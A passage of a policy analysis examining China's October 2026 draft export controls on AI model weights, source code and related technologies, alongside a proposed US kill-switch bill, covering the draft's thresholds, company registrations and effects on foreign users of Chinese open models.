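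Congress could define the government's power more clearly. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down advanced models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by law. Such a process could require officials to give reasons and let a judge review the order within days, and still allow an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

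Even a fair American process would leave a hospital in Lyon dependent on decisions made in Washington. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that the episode gives other countries a strong incentive to develop their own leading models or find less restrictive suppliers. Few can afford to develop their own soon. The hospital could instead rent chips in France and run Kimi K3, which would be somewhat less capable than the best closed models but would remain available if Washington ordered those models withdrawn.

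## China's draft export controls on weights and source code

An order from Washington can't stop a hospital in Lyon from running Kimi K3 on rented French chips, but the hospital relies on a company in Beijing for the next version. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on the technology behind the country's most capable AI models, including their weights and source code. Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026) lists 40 technologies to be controlled, 23 of them in AI, and was open for comment until 15 November. The ministries had apparently not published a final list by early December, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement.

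### The draft and the registration duty

The draft would add the 40 technologies to a catalogue that the ministries have revised several times since 2001, with 14 prohibited and 26 restricted. According to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence to export restricted ones, and can export all others freely once they register the contract. A parallel system under China's Export Control Law covers items with both civilian and military uses, according to *AI 企业出海（三）* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide for Chinese AI companies expanding abroad.

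The draft is milder than the plans reported in July. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the commerce ministry was consulting large AI and chip companies. The proposals could have limited foreign access to weights and restricted overseas production of Chinese-designed chips, according to Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs*. Under the October draft, companies could get automatic licences to publish AI technology and to have their chips made abroad.

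The registration duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can require registration in other cases by sending a notice. Companies must also register exports begun but not finished by 16 October. In questions and answers published the same day (商务部, 2026), the ministry adds that each company must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list, then tell officials who will receive it, in which country, for what purpose and at what price.

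Registration gives officials advance notice of deals they may want to control later, but it is not a licence, as Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) points out. The duty to register still applies, because it lasts until a revised catalogue takes effect and none has yet.

Chinese organisations have continued to publish their work. ITBear's *中国电信公开285B模型训练方法 昇腾集群承担核心算力* (2026) reports that in November China Telecom described how it trained a 285-billion-parameter model, mostly on Huawei's Ascend chips. By 2 December DeepSeek had published the inference code it uses to serve customers on the same chips. But China Telecom's model is far too small to meet the draft's size test, so its publication is weak evidence of how officials will treat the largest models.

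### Three tests for a large model

For large models, the draft restricts weights, checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods of training and inference. A company therefore couldn't avoid the controls by keeping the weights in China and sending its training code abroad. According to Token Runner's summary of the annex, a model is restricted if it meets any one of these tests:

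- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The compute threshold is the same as in the American AI Diffusion Rule, which the Chinese state think tank CCID had translated in *人工智能扩散框架* (赛迪智库, 2025) to help government departments. But compute and size can give very different results for a mixture-of-experts model. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so the rule of 6 gives the training data it would need to reach the compute threshold:

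**10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens**

This is nearly 11 times the data DeepSeek used for V3, and more than five times the earlier guess of 30 trillion tokens for K3. K3 probably falls far short of the compute test, but its 2.8 trillion total parameters easily meet the size test. A dense model with 2.8 trillion parameters would reach 10²⁶ FLOP after only 6 trillion tokens.

Total parameter count is a poor measure of ability, and a developer could stay below the two-trillion threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion. Parameter count is a better measure of how hard a model is to run. Even at 4 bits each, two trillion parameters take up 1 terabyte, which requires the memory of 13 H100s. The size test therefore covers models that few people can run themselves, while the top-ten test can cover a smaller model that is unusually good.

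The top-ten test is also the hardest to apply. Public rankings disagree, and a developer can't know during training where its finished model will rank. A model that met no other test could also become exportable once ten better ones had appeared. Since the leading models now change every few months, this test would often delay an export rather than prevent it.

The ministry hasn't named any models that meet the tests. Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, offers a reading of which ones do:

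| Model | Total parameters | Test it meets | Are its weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size | Yes |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion | Size | Yes, in an open version |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Size | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Top ten | Yes |

Because the draft excludes technology that is already public, only ERNIE 5.0's weights would need a licence.

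A model's training data can also bring it under control, whatever its size. China's data law has a category of "important data", whose leak could harm national security or the public interest, and a more sensitive category called "core data". The draft would restrict models trained on important data and then offered as a service, and would prohibit the export of those trained on core data. A medical model small enough to run on a laptop could therefore need a licence if it was trained on sensitive national health records.

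The other AI items include designs for AI chips made at 14 nanometres or below and technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. The draft also covers agents that can reliably break a job into at least 20 steps, coordinate at least 60 agents at once, or choose among at least 200 tools. It would restrict exports of AI methods for finding software flaws and prohibit exports of AI methods for generating malicious code. The ministry doesn't say whether either item would cover a general-purpose model that is good at hacking.

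### Services, copies and new releases

The ministry mainly considers whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The draft therefore does not restrict hosted access, in which a foreign customer sends questions to a model and gets answers back without receiving the model itself. Hosted access includes use through an API, which lets another company's software send requests to the model.

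| What a company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access abroad through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Installs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Publishes it as open source for the first time | Automatic licence |

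The draft treats the model as in the public domain once the company has published it, so nobody then needs a licence to send the weights abroad. The ministry says companies using the automatic licence will mostly be able to export as soon as they report. This resembles the American encryption rules of 2000, which required only an email to the government. The Chinese version could still be more restrictive, because an official has to issue a licence, even if it normally comes at once.

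Like the Diffusion Rule, the draft is oddly stricter about giving weights to one customer than about publishing them. Baidu would need an ordinary licence to install ERNIE 5.0 for a bank in Jakarta, but could get nearly automatic permission to publish the weights for anyone, including the bank. Baidu's unpublished training code and methods would remain restricted even then, as would Moonshot's for K3. A foreign company that bought Moonshot would want the code and methods far more than the weights, which it could already download.

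How the draft treats a company's own cloud matters because Chinese companies run models in data centres abroad, partly to reach chips they can't buy at home. The ministry describes such sites as relatively low-risk. It is less clear what would happen to a company that rents machines from a Malaysian data centre. If officials didn't count those machines as the company's own cloud, the company might need an ordinary Chinese licence for the weights, and the data centre might need an American licence for the chips.

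The American order of June 2026 instead covered any use of Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 by a foreign national, even though the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. Under the Chinese draft, Baidu would not need a licence to let a nurse in Nairobi use ERNIE 5.0 on its website, but it would need one to give her hospital a private copy. Chinese trade officials knew about the American order, since 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a bulletin from a trade centre in Shenzhen, listed the ban among its main news that month.

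China's draft controls are easier to apply, because a company knows whether it has sent a copy of its weights or source code abroad. But they don't stop a foreign user from getting help with a cyberattack through a hosted model, or a foreign competitor from distilling one.

### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the new registration within a week. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (玉渊谭天, 2026), a commentary from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that both had then published models and licensed them for use abroad. On 23 October MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open release and foreign licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner. The CCTV-linked account is the only source for the report about DeepSeek.

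*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registration didn't open a new market to the company. But the registration suggests that companies read the rule broadly. The announcement doesn't list open release among the events that require registration, but both companies evidently treated a licence attached to published weights as covered, since it permits people abroad to use Chinese technology.

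Zhipu also kept publishing, and the weights of its GLM-5.3 were public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). These releases are good evidence that Beijing didn't intend the announcement to stop open models immediately. They are weaker evidence about the final rules, because companies had a reason to publish before a licence became necessary.

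### What Chinese officials have said about openness

China's government has encouraged open models for some time. When Moonshot announced K3 in July, Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (科技日报, 2026) called it a new step for Chinese AI. The same month, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, cooperation and sharing.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading the speech as a promise to keep publishing weights. Xi's phrase about openness dates from a 2017 plan, written before modern language models existed. Xi's next point was that countries should be more aware of risks and keep AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the leadership wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

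Webster also explains that open release has suited Beijing so far because it puts Chinese technology into products around the world and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. It also helps start-ups attract investors and staff when they don't have enough chips to serve every user themselves. Cheap Chinese models put pressure on American companies' prices too, which some officials may see as a fair response to chip controls.

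Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for the Communist Party to restrict open weights than use by dissidents, which some observers expect to prompt restrictions. He thinks dissident use is unlikely to do so, since the government already monitors the platforms where a dissident would have to reach people. In the summer, American and British government testers found the best Chinese models well behind leading American ones at hacking. Zhipu's newest model had closed much of that gap by September, so weak hacking ability is now less of a reason for China to tolerate open weights.

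### A shield, a safety measure or a switch

One explanation for the draft is that Beijing wants to stop foreign companies from buying Chinese AI technology. Rong traces this to Manus, a Chinese start-up whose AI agent became famous in early 2025. Manus moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating the deal within two weeks and prohibited it in April 2026. In August Manus announced that it was independent again.

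The draft fits this explanation well. It requires a company to register when it comes under foreign control, and it restricts unpublished code and methods, which a buyer would most want. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who stress the need to keep core technologies from flowing abroad. The government stopped the Manus deal without the new controls, but only after the company had moved and found a buyer. Under the draft, officials could have intervened when the technology left for Singapore, if Manus's agent had met the thresholds.

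The ministry emphasises safety, saying that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI-generated malicious code against power networks and military systems, and that countries must keep AI under human control. This is a sensible reason to ban exports of software built for attacks. It explains the treatment of large models much less well, because a criminal abroad could download a model that its developer had published under an automatic licence.

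Yuyuan Tantian answers that objection by arguing that training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for dangers takes far fewer. Open weights therefore let many more researchers and governments look for problems. This is true, but they would find any dangers only after publication, which is too late. The automatic licence would improve safety only if officials tested models first and sometimes refused, and the ministry has not described any such test.

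In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that China is not stopping the supply of open models now but is using the draft to warn that it could. The three tests cover nearly all the models that foreigners would miss most, and officials could make the automatic licence slower or harder to get without announcing a ban. China has used licences this way before. In April 2025 it began requiring them for seven rare-earth elements, and within weeks slow approvals had forced some foreign car factories to stop work.

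The evidence for this reading is mostly about what officials could do. Webster notes that they could already have stopped Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means, and chose not to. The new system would make it easier to block particular models and to defend doing so as ordinary export control. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reported over the summer that restrictions might cover open-weight models and future versions, so Beijing had at least considered a stricter policy. In September, it threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies over distillation.

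The draft best fits the aim of preventing acquisitions, since it is strictest about transfers of unpublished technology and most lenient about services and open releases. Whatever the controls' original purpose, officials would also be able to use them to hold up exports, because they can delay any licence that they can grant automatically.

### Countries that use Chinese weights

If Beijing stopped new open releases, people who had already downloaded Chinese weights would lose only the later versions. At first this would hardly affect translating documents or answering routine questions, but it would matter more for programming and cybersecurity, where a model can fall well behind within a year.

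Thorbecke expects start-ups and research institutions around the world to suffer more than the Chinese companies, because so many have turned to Chinese models instead of expensive American ones. Switching to a substitute such as Meta's somewhat weaker Muse Spark Open would be a setback rather than a disaster, but Meta would have less reason to keep publishing strong models if it faced less Chinese competition.

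Customers with a private copy of a closed Chinese model would be more exposed, because each new version their supplier installed on their servers could need a licence. They could avoid the licence requirement by using the model through an API, but then the supplier could cut them off at any time, and their data might have to be sent to China.

The effects may also depend on a country's relations with Beijing, because the ministry promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025. This preference is much milder than the American caps on chips, but it gives governments a reason to join. The ministry nonetheless says the controls don't target any country, and Yuyuan Tantian contrasts them with the Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into groups.

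A country with enough chips and engineers could improve the last published model on its own, as Moonshot did when it turned K3 into K3.1 Pro. Many governments could afford the chips, but they would find it harder to replace Moonshot's training data and know-how, which Beijing could keep in China under the draft.
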